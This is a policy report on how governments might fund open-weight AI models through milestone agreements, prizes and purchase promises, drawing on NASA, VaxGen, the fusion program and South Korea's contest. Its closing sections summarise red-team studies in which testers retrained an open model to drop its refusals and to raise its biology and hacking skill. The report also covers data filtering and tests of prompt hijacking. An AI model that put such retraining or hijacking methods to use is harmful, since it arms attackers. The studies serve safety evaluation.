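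Uncertainty about the safety standard raises the price further. A developer wants to know the tests before spending $100 million, but the government will want to add tests as it learns about new dangers. The government could promise to pay for any model that passes the safety evaluation in force on the day of submission. If that lowered the developer's estimated chance of payment from 50% to 40%, the promised payment would have to rise from $288 million to $360 million. The extra $72 million may be worth paying, because the cheaper promise binds the government to tests that will be two years old when the model is submitted.

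With a purchase promise, as with a prize, the developer owes the government nothing until it asks for payment, so it can release a model that would fail the conditions for payment. Purchase promises suit companies whose rich backers trust the government to keep its word through a change of administration. Fist attributes the success of Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to develop COVID-19 vaccines, to a mix of purchase promises and other rewards for results, so it is hard to tell how much the promises contributed. The Institute for Progress recommends purchase promises for tools that reveal how AI models work internally. Such tools suit purchase promises better than open models do, because an agency could buy and use them.

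### Payment by use

A funder can also hold off paying until somebody uses the model. *A marketplace for mission-ready AI*, an Atlantic Council memo (Long, Patel and Kandasamy, 2025), proposes this for the US Defense Department. Companies would pay for access to the department's computers and train models on its images, sonar recordings and other data. The department would vet each model for performance, security and ethics before listing it in a catalogue. Military units would then choose models and pay by the month, with no money up front. This is only a proposal, and Kandasamy runs a company that sells military AI and helps fund the Atlantic Council commission whose principles the memo follows.

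The companies would bear all the risk, so the scheme suits those that already have a product or can adapt one cheaply. The marketplace is "open" to competing suppliers, but the plan does not require them to publish their weights. If they did, the department could run the models for free, though it could still agree to pay developers for that use. It could count the use because the models would run on government machines. Nobody can reliably count how often people run an open-weight model elsewhere, and paying per download would reward developers for automated traffic, which already distorts the figures.

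The vetting would control what military units use, but not what a company publishes elsewhere. Still, monthly payments, unlike a single payment on delivery, give the developer a reason to maintain the model afterwards. An agency could add a small monthly payment to another form of funding, and pay the developer of an open model for as long as it fixed faults and released corrected versions.

### Why NASA's milestone agreements were not purchases

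A milestone agreement can bind the developer long before the model exists. The developer can promise at the start to let an evaluator test the model and not to publish it without approval, and this promise still holds if the developer later decides it no longer wants the money. Milestone payments do not require a particular legal form, so a government can write them into an ordinary contract. NASA chose an "other transaction" agreement because it wanted to avoid many of the rules that come with ordinary contracts.

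No statute defines "other transaction", as Halchin (2011) explains in *Other Transaction (OT) Authority*. These agreements are legally binding, and only agencies that Congress has authorised may sign them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority*. Congress gave this power to NASA in 1958 and to DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, in 1989. Other transactions lie outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main rulebook for purchases. Although they are also exempt from the law that requires open competition for contracts, as the Congressional Research Service's *Noncompetitive Federal Contract Awards* notes, NASA held a competition for COTS.

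The Defense Department uses other transaction agreements because these freedoms attract companies that would not otherwise work for the government, according to *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO). MITRE's *Expanding Other Transaction Authority* (2026) also notes that the agreements appeal to newcomers. MITRE's *DoW Other Transactions* records that in March 2025 the defense secretary made them the default for much of the military's software.

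Rocketplane Kistler, the company that NASA dropped from COTS, challenged NASA's use of this power when NASA opened a competition for the leftover money. The company protested that NASA was buying research for its own benefit and should have used a procurement contract. By law, an agency must use a procurement contract when its principal purpose is to acquire something for the government's direct benefit or use. It may use another kind of agreement when the principal purpose is to support or stimulate a public purpose.

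In *Rocketplane Kistler* (2008), GAO rejected the protest. NASA had argued that the agreement would give it no spacecraft, hardware, designs or delivery service, and no right to use the spacecraft later. The companies, not NASA, proposed what they would demonstrate and when. GAO accepted that the main aim was to stimulate a market from which NASA might later buy. NASA's hope of benefiting as a customer did not make the development agreement a purchase, and NASA signed separate contracts for the deliveries.

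An open model seems to fit this reasoning because its benefits go to everyone who downloads it. A release gate should not change that, since it protects the public and gives the agency nothing to use. But the more an agency dictates the design, or asks for features that only its own staff need, the more the agreement looks like a purchase. An agency that wants the model mainly for itself should use a procurement contract or another legal authority. GAO's *NASA Funded Space Act Agreements* (2011) explains that the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security can use other transactions to acquire prototypes for their own benefit, but NASA cannot.

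The same audit found a weakness that an AI program could easily repeat. NASA's policy for these agreements required officials to consider whether the cost was reasonable and the legal form appropriate, but not to assess safety or technical risk. NASA officials said that a risk assessment was unnecessary when the agency was not buying anything, because its partners bore most of those risks. That reasoning fails for an open-weight model, because a hospital attacked with the model's help would suffer harm that the developer might not share. An agency would have to assess that risk before signing, even if its rules for other transactions did not require it.

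NASA became more cautious when it planned to carry astronauts. Meeting its own transport needs was now a main objective, and it had to certify that the spacecraft were safe. After considering whether it could impose its certification requirements on the companies, NASA decided in 2011 that it could not use such an agreement for the next phase. Officials who manage these agreements need better judgement because they have fewer standard rules to rely on. The auditors also found that NASA did not train these officials, although Homeland Security required training and a high-level certificate for its own.

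### When a milestone agreement is the wrong choice

The table compares the funding options for an agency that wants an open-weight model. The agency can combine them, for example by paying for milestones during development and then paying a monthly fee for maintenance.

| Form | Who loses if the model fails | When money moves | Hold over the developer before release | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
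| Grant | Mostly the funder | During the work | Good, if the award includes a release gate and much of the money is unpaid | Universities and nonprofits; open-ended research |
| Partnership in kind | Mostly the developer | Never, though the funder may supply computing power | Weak, unless the funder supplies computing power in stages | Companies that have money but need data or testers |
| Prize | The entrants | After judging | None over an entrant who gives up the prize, unless the entry rules provide it | Small teams with a narrow, testable problem |
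| Purchase promise | The developer and its investors | On delivery | None until the developer seeks payment | Companies with patient backers |
| Payment by use | The developer | Monthly, after adoption | None over publication elsewhere | Companies with a finished product |
| Milestone agreement | Both, in proportion to what each has spent | After each verified result | Good, if the agreement forbids early release and a large payment remains | Companies that can pay part of the cost and earn it back |

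A milestone agreement is a poor way to pay for research whose result nobody can describe in advance. Duraisamy (2026), in *Some insights from the Genesis Mission University Summit 02/18*, reports that participants complained about this in the Energy Department's wider AI program. They felt that its concrete milestones and timelines suited exploiting known ideas, while the scientific problems called for exploration and a tolerance for failure. A developer paid by milestone has good reason to choose the method most likely to meet the next one. If the agency wants a new way to make safeguards survive retraining, for instance, it should give grants to several groups and expect most of them to fail.

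Fixed payments can also be wrong for work that has a clear goal but an unpredictable cost. A company will either decline the work or demand a high price to cover the risk of an overrun. If it has already signed, it may cut whatever the milestones do not measure. Neenan and Fiorentino (2026), in *Types of Federal Procurement Contracts*, suggest that Congress consider how the legal preference for fixed prices affects high-risk purchases. A cost-plus contract may be better when the government needs a model for its own use and nobody can estimate the cost, even though it gives the company only a weak incentive to save money.

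The developer's finances may also rule out milestones. Ai2 has no obvious way to earn back a cost share from models it gives away, and a start-up in Arcee's position may run out of money between payments. The agency could cover the whole cost through milestones, but it would then lose the investors' judgement, which is how NASA learned that Rocketplane Kistler was in trouble. A rich company such as Amazon may not need the money enough to accept a release gate.

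If a suitable open model already exists, the agency may not need to pay for development. It could instead pay for independent testing, or offer free hosting to models that pass. The Institute for Progress proposes something similar for American models on the government's shared research computers.

Finally, an agency should not sign a milestone agreement if it cannot tell whether the developer has reached the milestones. NASA could borrow engineers to check rocket designs, but an agency with two AI specialists and a large budget would have to take the developer's word about much of what it was paying for, including the model's safety. Such an agency would do better to spend the first year's money on hiring staff or an independent evaluator.

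## Writing the milestones and setting the prices

An agency has to divide its goal into results that an outsider can check, and put a price and a date on each one. If it just offered to pay for "a strong and safe open model", it and the developer would argue about whether the model was strong or safe. The agency also has to decide how much the developer should contribute, how many developers to fund and when either side may stop. Earlier programs for an anthrax vaccine, fusion power plants and Korean language models all had trouble with some of these decisions, and the vaccine contract with nearly all of them.

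### VaxGen's anthrax vaccine

In November 2004, three years after letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ordered 75 million doses of a new vaccine from VaxGen, a small company in California. The fixed price was $877.5 million, and HHS would pay nothing until VaxGen delivered. VaxGen had two years to produce the first 25 million doses. It never delivered any, and HHS ended the contract in December 2006.

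According to GAO's *Project Bioshield* (2007), an HHS official put the vaccine's chance of success at 80% to 90%, while a key VaxGen official put it at 10% to 15%. Industry experts told GAO that a vaccine at that stage had about a 30% chance and usually needed another five to eight years.

VaxGen still had reasons to sign. A 10% to 15% chance of $877.5 million is worth between $88 million and $132 million before costs, and a small company can't lose more than it owns. VaxGen's officials also expected HHS to be flexible about the deadline, and in May 2006 HHS extended it by two years. VaxGen told BioWorld that it had "objected strenuously" to the government's terms but was too small to argue. An agency therefore shouldn't take a company's willingness to sign as evidence that it can do the work.

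The requirements also became clearer only after the price was fixed. Seven months into the contract, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on the data it would want before allowing an unlicensed vaccine in an emergency. VaxGen asked what this meant for its own vaccine in December 2005, got an answer in January and concluded that it would need a lot more testing, which it had to pay for itself. HHS blamed VaxGen for not asking the FDA sooner, and argued that nobody can know the exact requirements for a vaccine at the start of development. GAO replied that HHS should then have foreseen how changing requirements would affect a company with a fixed price and a two-year deadline. HHS may well be right about vaccines, but that makes it harder to defend a contract with those terms.

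VaxGen eventually lost its contract because it could not show that its vaccine would stay stable in storage. It had been working on stability under earlier development contracts with the National Institutes of Health, and the tests were already late when HHS placed its order. In November 2006 the FDA put the next clinical trial on hold because the stability data were inadequate. VaxGen missed the milestone of starting that trial, and HHS terminated the contract.

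VaxGen received only $1.5 million under the purchase contract, according to CBS News' *Millions Wasted On Anthrax Vaccine Search?*, although other federal awards for the same vaccine totaled about $100 million. One commentator told BioWorld that the case showed why the government was right not to pay before delivery. Congress concluded otherwise, and in the same month it allowed HHS to pay up to half of such a contract in milestone payments. Paying only on delivery protected the government's money, but it left the government waiting two years for a vaccine that the supplier did not expect to finish on time.

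A milestone schedule would have helped if it had put the stability tests first and made everything else depend on them. HHS could then have learned about the problem for a few million dollars, though it could also have learned about it for free by asking its colleagues why the existing tests were late. Officials in a hurry can ignore the information they get from milestones.

### The fusion program

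The Energy Department modelled its Milestone-Based Fusion Development Program partly on COTS. In May 2023 it chose eight companies to design pilot power plants and set aside $46 million for the first 18 months, an average of less than $6 million each. The U.S. Department of Energy's *New Awards from DOE Will Support Acceleration of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2025) explains the terms. Each company negotiates technical and business milestones with the department and pays more than half the cost of meeting them. Independent experts check each result before the department pays.

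The negotiations took 13 months. Nuclear News' *Fusion fired up?* (2025) reports that they ended in June 2024, two years after Congress first funded the program. Fusion companies could tolerate the delay because they hope to run a plant in the mid-2030s, but an AI target would probably be obsolete before anyone signed.

The department was much faster in 2025, when it offered $10 million to new companies and another $15 million for work that would help them or the existing eight. Applicants had about three weeks after the public briefing to submit a full proposal. Nuclear News' *DOE opens Milestone fusion pilot plant program to new companies and teams* (2025) reported that they could still negotiate their milestones, but that the department offered standard terms on matters such as intellectual property. An AI program could also publish the milestones and prices, so each team would propose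 only its model, dates and tests of usefulness.

By January 2025, seven months after the negotiations ended, three of the eight companies had met technical milestones. The department listed five results, of which three were computer models or choices between designs and two were a demonstration of ion-beam focusing and a working magnet coil. Most of the hardware was due in the next phase, after each company had presented an early design and a technology plan.

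One objection is that a company can nearly always produce a design, while a machine may not work. Experts can reject a bad report, but they have to judge whether it is credible, and those who have spent months with a company may judge generously. The department did require each of the five results to meet a numerical standard, but it treats most of those standards as the companies' protected information, so outsiders cannot tell how demanding they were.

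Still, $46 million could not have bought eight large machines, and it makes sense to check a design before paying to build it. The weakness is that the companies could reach the hardware phase only if Congress provided more money and they negotiated new milestones. Congress had authorised $415 million through 2027, but authorised money still has to be appropriated. A company deciding in 2023 whether to join could therefore count on some federal help with designing its machine, but very little with building it.

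The eight companies raised more than $350 million from private investors after their selection, and the department credits its $46 million with attracting that money. The program probably did attract some of it, since a company can show investors that independent experts have approved its work. But the department counts from May 2023, more than a year before the last agreements were ready, and it chose companies that were already good at raising money. Without knowing what similar companies raised over the same period, nobody can say how much the program added.

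### South Korea's contest

South Korea already has a large public program for open language models. It began in June 2025 and aims to build models that Korean organisations can train and run without depending on foreign companies. Fifteen groups applied, and the Ministry of Science and ICT chose five, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and Upstage. About every six months, the ministry would judge their models and drop one team, until two remained. Kan, Wang and Patel (2026), in *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, put the government's total budget at about $350 million.

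The ministry's support is mainly computing power and data, which it provides at the start of each stage, so a team that fails has already used its share. The ministry's leverage is that it can refuse to support a team in the next stage.

In January 2026, the ministry announced that NC AI had come last in the first round, which should have left four teams. But it also removed Naver, which had passed the performance tests. Naver's model used parts from Alibaba's Qwen to turn images and sound into a form the language model could process. Naver argued that these parts were separate from the language model and that it could replace them at any time. According to Kan and colleagues, the ministry had not made clear what teams could borrow. It decided only after the teams had submitted their models that they could copy a foreign design but had to train every component themselves, from scratch.

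Both positions were reasonable. A model that depends on Alibaba's weights is not fully independent, but Naver might have trained its own parts if it had known the rule. DigitalToday reported that the ministry then had to run an extra competition to fill the empty place. Motif Technologies, a start-up with fewer than 30 people, won and began the second round later than its rivals.

In that round, benchmarks counted for 40 points, a panel of experts for 35 and users for 25. The table combines the scores that 최, 안 and 서 (2026) reported in *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순* with each model's result on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, from The Asia Business Daily's *Motif Scores High on AAII Benchmark but Eliminated in Second Evaluation* (2026). (This is a different index from the one on which Kimi scored 337.)

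| Team | Intelligence Index | Benchmarks (of 40) | Experts (of 35) | Users (of 25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 35 | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 37 | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 31 | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 47 | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

Motif was eliminated despite having the best benchmark results by a wide margin. Without the users' scores, Upstage would have had 51.8 points, Motif 51.7, SK Telecom 51.5 and LG 50.1, so LG would have been eliminated instead. Kan and colleagues complain that the users knew whose model they were testing and that nobody has published the tasks. The experts scored criteria such as "future plans" and "ecosystem impact", on which large companies have an advantage.

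In its defence, the ministry says it wanted models people would use. It also says it discussed the criteria with the teams, who did not object when it sent them the final version. Benchmarks can also mislead, and some people in the industry suspected one team of tuning its model to the index, though Artificial Analysis found no evidence of systematic memorisation. But the ministry at first published only the names of the three successful teams. It released the full scores nine days later, after Motif had asked for them and the other teams had agreed. By then Motif had filed a formal objection, which the ministry said it would examine mainly for faults in procedure.

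The contest did not require models to pass a safety check. A Korean benchmark worth 15 points covered safety along with language, suitability to context and reliability, so a team could make up for poor safety with good Korean. The teams also published their models in July, weeks before the ministry announced the results, so the judges' findings could not have kept any model private. South Korea's government has separately evaluated the safety of a domestic model, Kanana Essence 1.5, according to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise*, but that model was not in the contest.

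The official target was at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. The top score on the August index was 63, which would make the target about 60. Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) puts it at a little over 57, which is closer to 95% of the third-best model's score. No Korean team came near either figure, but three still advanced because the ministry was ranking the teams against each other. Under that system, one team had to lose and three would continue, however well or badly they all did.

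By late August the minister was publicly doubting whether criteria drawn up so long before still made sense. 서 (2026) reported in *배경훈 "독파모 평가 방식 재검토"…3차 평가 '무빙 타깃' 적용* that the ministry now plans a "moving target" for the third round, which it will set with the companies it is judging. In September there were reports that the ministry might cancel the round. It has since confirmed that it will choose two winners, probably in February 2027.

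The ministry has also planned a separate program, with 4.7 trillion won (roughly $3 billion) for a much stronger model. According to 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*, Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said that giving each team another thousand chips would not close the gap and that the money had to go to fewer recipients. He thinks it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with the richest American companies, but hopes to come close to the best Chinese open models. 이 (2026) reported in *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다* that the ministry plans to invite applications in December and choose whom to invest in at about the time the contest ends. The contest's two winners will not automatically get any of this money, though Ryu is considering some advantage for them because they had reason to expect continued support.

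### Turning a goal into a result that someone can check

A milestone such as "the developer completes a state-of-the-art open model" would lead straight to a dispute like Motif's. A usable version might read as follows:

> By 30 June 2028 the developer gives the evaluator the final weights and the software to run them. The evaluator runs the twelve tests in Annex A, with the settings listed in that annex, on its own computers. The developer meets the milestone if the model reaches the stated score on at least ten tests. The evaluator reports within 20 working days, and the funder pays within five more.

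The evaluator uses its own computers so that the developer cannot run a different model from the one it hands over. The annex fixes the settings because a model often scores higher with more time or several attempts. The developer has to pass only ten of the twelve tests, so one faulty test can't make it lose the payment. The evaluator also has a deadline, because the developer has to keep paying its staff while it waits for the money. The milestone sets a threshold instead of ranking the teams, so one team's payment does not depend on how well the others do.

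Words such as "from scratch" need the same treatment. If the funder wants an independent model, the agreement can list the outside components developers may use and require them to train everything else from random starting weights. Some cases will still be unforeseen, so developers should be able to ask about them before training and get a written answer within ten days. The funder should send that answer to every team. Naver would then have known about the encoders in time to replace them.

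Usefulness is harder to define, but an agency can still measure it rather than rely on impressions. *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언* (서, 2026) collected suggestions from Korean academics and an industry executive after Motif's elimination. They asked for specific targets set in advance and for repeatable measurements, such as response time, running cost and whether the model can work with other software. One also wanted the judges to record which version they had tested and with what interface, since a good interface can make a weak model seem better. If users score the models, they should not know whose model they are using.

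A milestone in the middle of training is useful because most of the money is spent on training. Developers regularly save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, as they train. To verify that training is going as described, the evaluator can choose two consecutive checkpoints at random and repeat the training between them with the data that the developer says it used. It should end up with nearly the same weights. Small differences are normal because large computers do not always add numbers in the same order. Repeating one short stretch costs far less than repeating the whole training run, and the developer would find it difficult to fake the result if it did not know which stretch the evaluator would choose. The evaluator can also test the latest checkpoint and compare the results with the progress that the developer predicted in its plan.

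### A schedule for a $200 million project

Suppose an agency funds three teams, each with a $200 million project. Each team can earn half of that, $100 million, in six payments. The table shows the payments and what each stage might cost the team. These costs are assumptions, but for nearly any large model, most of the costs will come before the third payment. The last column compares the remaining costs with the remaining payments. Figures are in millions of dollars and exclude the evaluator's fee, which the agency pays separately.

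| Result | Payment | Paid so far | Cost of this stage | Position of a team that goes on from here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing | 0 | 0 | 0 | Needs 100 from other sources |
| Plan and data record | 10 | 10 | 20 | Needs 90 |
| Verified mid-training checkpoint | 20 | 30 | 80 | Needs 30 |
| Finished model | 25 | 55 | 80 | Gains 25 |
| Safety evaluations completed, whatever they show | 20 | 75 | 8 | Gains 13 |
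| Release decision carried out, either way | 15 | 90 | 2 | Breaks even |
| A year of follow-up duties | 10 | 100 | 10 | Finished |

The first payment is small because the team earns it with documents, and the fusion program shows how open those are to dispute. The second and third pay for things an evaluator can run. After them, $45 million is still unpaid, whereas Orbital had only $2.5 million left to earn for its flight to the space station. The team earns the fourth payment by going through the evaluations, whatever the results, so it has less reason to press the evaluator for good ones. It earns the fifth by carrying out the release decision, and the amount is the same whether the model is published or withheld.

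If one team stops after the second payment and another after the third, the agency has paid them $30 million and $55 million. With $100 million for the team that finishes, it spends $185 million of its $300 million. The agency can still get some value from the $85 million if the agreements let it pass the two teams' data records to other developers. The agreements should also specify who may publish the model of a team that leaves early. A team that leaves after the third payment has a complete model that hasn't been tested for safety, so its promise not to publish without approval must still bind it after the payments end.

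The schedule requires teams to cover more than their 50% share of the cost until later payments arrive. Just before the third payment, a team has spent $180 million and received $30 million, so it must find $150 million even though its final share is only $100 million. The agency could move some of the third payment to another checkpoint halfway through the remaining training. Moving $10 million would reduce the largest gap to $140 million, but the agency would then pay more to a team that might not finish. Larger early payments would reduce the gap further but leave the agency less to hold back at the end.

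An agency should also question the $200 million. Kan and colleagues estimate that Motif spent only about $15 million on computing for its model, including experiments. Salaries and data would add to that, and a model that competed with Kimi would cost more, but the gap is large enough that it may be worth asking for bids. The agency can set each milestone's share of the payment in advance and let each team propose a total. Very low bids need as much scrutiny as high ones, because VaxGen's example suggests that a desperate company will promise almost anything.

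Safety evaluations are especially likely to change after signing, as the FDA's requirements did. The fourth payment could cover a fixed amount of testing, say 60 days of work with the evaluator and a set amount of computing. The evaluator could choose whichever tests seemed most important at the time. If the agency wanted more testing, it would pay a daily rate fixed in the agreement. That way, the developer would know its costs before the tests were chosen.

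### When a team will quit

A team that is thinking clearly decides whether to go on by comparing what it still has to spend with what it can still gain, ignoring what it has already spent. After the checkpoint in the example, a team still has to spend $100 million and can earn another $70 million from the agency. It will go on only if it expects at least $30 million from other sources, such as selling technical support or using the model in its own products.

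Suppose a team expects to earn $120 million this way, but when it is halfway through training, another company releases an equally good model for free. The team now expects only $20 million, so it quits after the checkpoint. If the rival model had appeared a few months later, just after the team finished its own, the team would have continued through the evaluations, because the remaining payments exceed the remaining costs by $25 million. Teams are therefore most likely to quit before or during the expensive part of training, and the agency can expect a team that finishes its model to stay for the safety work.

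Technical risk makes quitting more likely. If the team thinks it has only a 70% chance of turning the checkpoint into a model that meets the third milestone, it must expect about $64 million from other sources if it succeeds, instead of $30 million. If its chips and engineers could earn a profit of $40 million on another project, the team also needs that much more from this one. A rich company with many good projects may therefore abandon an agreement that a start-up would gladly continue.

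A team could also leave the agreement by publishing the finished model without waiting for the evaluations. It would lose $45 million in payments but save $20 million in further expenses, for a net loss of $25 million. A start-up hoping to raise $500 million might think a spectacular early release was worth more than that. Losing the payments would not deter such a team, so the agreement has to prohibit early release and let the agency enforce the ban in court.

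The agency needs its own right to end the agreement. If a team misses a date, the agency could allow 90 days and then end the agreement without further payment. It should publish its reasons for any longer extension, because developers who expect flexibility, as VaxGen did, will promise unrealistic dates. Ending the agreement is more difficult when the team has done everything it promised but the project has become pointless. A general right to cancel would frighten investors, which is why NASA gave it up. The agency could instead buy a limited right by promising $10 million to any team it drops after a successful checkpoint. In the case of the free rival model, it would pay $10 million and save the remaining $70 million. The team would still lose the rest of what it had spent, so some companies would ask for a larger fee.

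### How much the developer should pay

A cost share makes a developer risk its own money on its own estimates. It would have been a useful test for VaxGen, whose officials privately thought they had little chance of succeeding. But the larger the share, the fewer developers of open models can expect to earn it back.

At a 50% share, each team in the example must expect $100 million from other sources before it signs. At 25% it needs only $50 million, but the agency's $300 million then pays for two teams instead of three. A high share also favors large companies. Motif had raised only $17 million in total by September 2026, so it could not have joined a program that asked for $100 million, although by that index it built the best model in the Korean contest. To attract such companies, an agency could offer some smaller projects or ask developers below a certain size for a lower share. Rich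 companies should be able to pay more than half, and there is little reason to fund one that can't.

The agency also has to check that the developer contributes as much as it claims. A developer that owns its chips can claim a high price for using them. If its $200 million budget includes $120 million for computing that it could rent elsewhere for $80 million, the project really costs $160 million. The agency's $100 million then covers 62.5% of the cost, and the developer covers 37.5% instead of the agreed 50%. The agency can avoid this by valuing computing at the lowest price the developer has recently charged or paid, and by counting only money the developer has already spent.

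### How many teams to fund

If three teams each have an independent 60% chance of finishing, the chance that all three fail is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, so the chance that at least one finishes is about 94%. With two teams it would be 84%, and with four about 97%.

To judge whether the third team is worth it, suppose that a team that fails is equally likely to stop after the second payment or the third. The agency then expects to pay each team $77 million on average. It spends this much on the third team to raise the chance of getting a model by 9.6 percentage points, which makes sense if a finished model is worth at least $800 million to the public. For the fourth team, the model would have to be worth $2 billion. (This assumes that a second finished model has no value. In fact it would give users a choice and the agency a comparison, so the true thresholds are lower.)

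The calculation overstates the value of large programs, because teams often fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a 20% chance of something that would stop every team, such as a chip shortage or a free model that makes the program pointless, and that each team otherwise has a 75% chance of success. Each team still has a 60% chance overall, but the chance of getting at least one model is now only 79% with three teams, against 75% with two, so the third team adds less than half as much as before. An additional team is worth more if its methods and suppliers differ from those of the other teams.

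Giving each team more money might also improve its chances. If the agency divided its $300 million between two teams, each could run a $300 million project instead of a $200 million one. If that raised each team's chance from 60% to 75%, the chance of at least one success would again be about 94%, and the models would probably be better. Ryu makes this argument for concentrating South Korea's money. Motif is a good reason to fund more teams, since it beat much larger companies on the benchmarks with less than a tenth of the money in this example. Nobody knows in advance which team will do that next, so an agency that picks very few teams needs great confidence in its judgement.

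It could try to get both benefits by funding three teams up to the checkpoint and then only the best one. That would cost at most $160 million. But each of the other two teams would have spent $100 million and received $30 million, losing $70 million without missing a milestone. Companies would ask for much more money to accept that risk. South Korea could run such a contest partly because it supplied the chips itself.

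The agency can add variety more cheaply by keeping the competition open to new teams. The Energy Department invited new fusion companies in 2025 because the first eight no longer represented the field, and NASA gave Rocketplane Kistler's unspent money to Orbital. In the example, the two teams that quit leave $115 million unspent, enough to pay a new team in full. If the agency publishes its terms and prices at the start, it can sign up that team in weeks instead of negotiating for another year.

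## Choosing safety evaluations for a model anyone can modify

In the $200 million example, the fourth payment covers 60 days of safety testing. The agreement still has to specify which dangers to test for, which version of the model to test and what happens after a bad result. People who download the weights can train out the model's refusals, so testing only the published version can understate the danger.

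In 2025, before OpenAI published its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, it ran a test made up of long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The model refused to answer and scored zero. OpenAI then trained a copy to stop refusing and to do better at biology, and the copy scored above the baseline for human experts. An agency that had tested only the published version would have learned that the model refused such questions, but not how well it could answer them after being modified.

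### Testing what a model could become

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI made that copy and others like it. The researchers imitated a hypothetical attacker who has good engineers and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but lacks the means to build such a model from scratch. For biology, they trained the model to use a web browser and gave it data that experts had helped prepare. For hacking, they trained it on 264 practice challenges.

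They compared the results with three open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create a known threat.

On OpenAI's four biology tests, the retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. On four tests from SecureBio, a nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model. The hacking results were lower. Retraining improved the score on the hardest challenges by less than the margin of error, and no model could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. Most failures came from poor time management, misusing tools or stopping too soon, and had little to do with security.

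According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group reviewed this work and concluded that the model did not reach "High" in either field, even after retraining. OpenAI then published the weights.

An agency could copy most of this design, but the estimate may be wrong in either direction. OpenAI retrained its own model and not the other companies' open models, so it probably exaggerated how much gpt-oss added to what attackers already had. Someone with better data might also have got further than OpenAI did, because its training data for both fields was fairly small and it did not try restoring the dangerous documents it had filtered out before the original training. The result of a worst-case test depends on the testers' skill and budget, so the agreement should state how much the evaluator may spend on retraining.

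### Keeping dangerous material out of the training data

A developer can also try to prevent a model from learning dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models with 6.9 billion weights, trained from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same data. The strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats, which came to 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in the final stage. A gentler version used a small language model to check the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones in the final stage. The checking added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

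The filtered models performed much worse than the unfiltered one on the dangerous topics and about as well on other subjects. The researchers then tried to add the missing knowledge through further training. The filtered models were still substantially resistant after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, usually fail within a few hundred steps.

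This is encouraging, but the attack took only 17 hours on two chips, and a determined attacker could continue for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think good data would be harder to get than computing power. They note that the dataset they used and its tests cost their makers more than $200,000. Filtering also fails if the attacker already has the information. When the researchers gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, it answered well. Combining retraining with such passages defeated every defence they tried.

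It is also unclear how well filtering works on larger models. OpenAI roughly halved its use of several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss was as good at biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability that OpenAI had trained without this cut. Half of a large dataset may be enough to learn from.

Moonshot tried filtering on a much larger model, to address a different danger. While developing Kimi K3.1 Pro, it noticed that the model's hacking ability rose with further training, although nobody had set out to teach it that. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced the rise to security material in its general data and security tasks among its training exercises. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

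To measure the effect of filtering, Moonshot tested two versions of the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. Each version received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. The version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0% (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*; Maier). The earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Filtering therefore prevented about a sixth of the improvement over K3.

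The effect was probably small partly because Moonshot AI began late. *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with more training, so the model started with whatever K3 had already learned. Hacking also depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Someone might recover the lost 9.5 points by training the published model on security material, and comparing two unmodified versions can't show how long that would take.

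The cut may still have been worthwhile. In Moonshot's test, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%, so the unfiltered Kimi would have beaten it, but the released one did not. Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", but it defines that frontier by closed models that have been public for at least three months. This standard is generous because the owner of a closed model can ban an attacker.

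The developer has to filter the training data before it spends most of its money, and adding a filter later could mean training the model again. The agency should therefore ask for the filtering plan as part of the first milestone, when the developer hands over its data record. It could also ask the developer to train two small models, with and without the filter, and let the evaluator try to retrain the filtered one. That would cost little and would give some warning if the filter was useless.

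### What the US government tests

The obvious evaluator for an American program is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its most detailed recent work on an open model is *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI downloaded the Chinese model's weights, ran them on its own servers, and tested the model's hacking ability and its general ability in mathematics, science and programming. It also tested whether the model refused dangerous requests and whether attackers could hijack it by hiding instructions in emails or documents. CAISI separately tested an earlier Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, for censorship.

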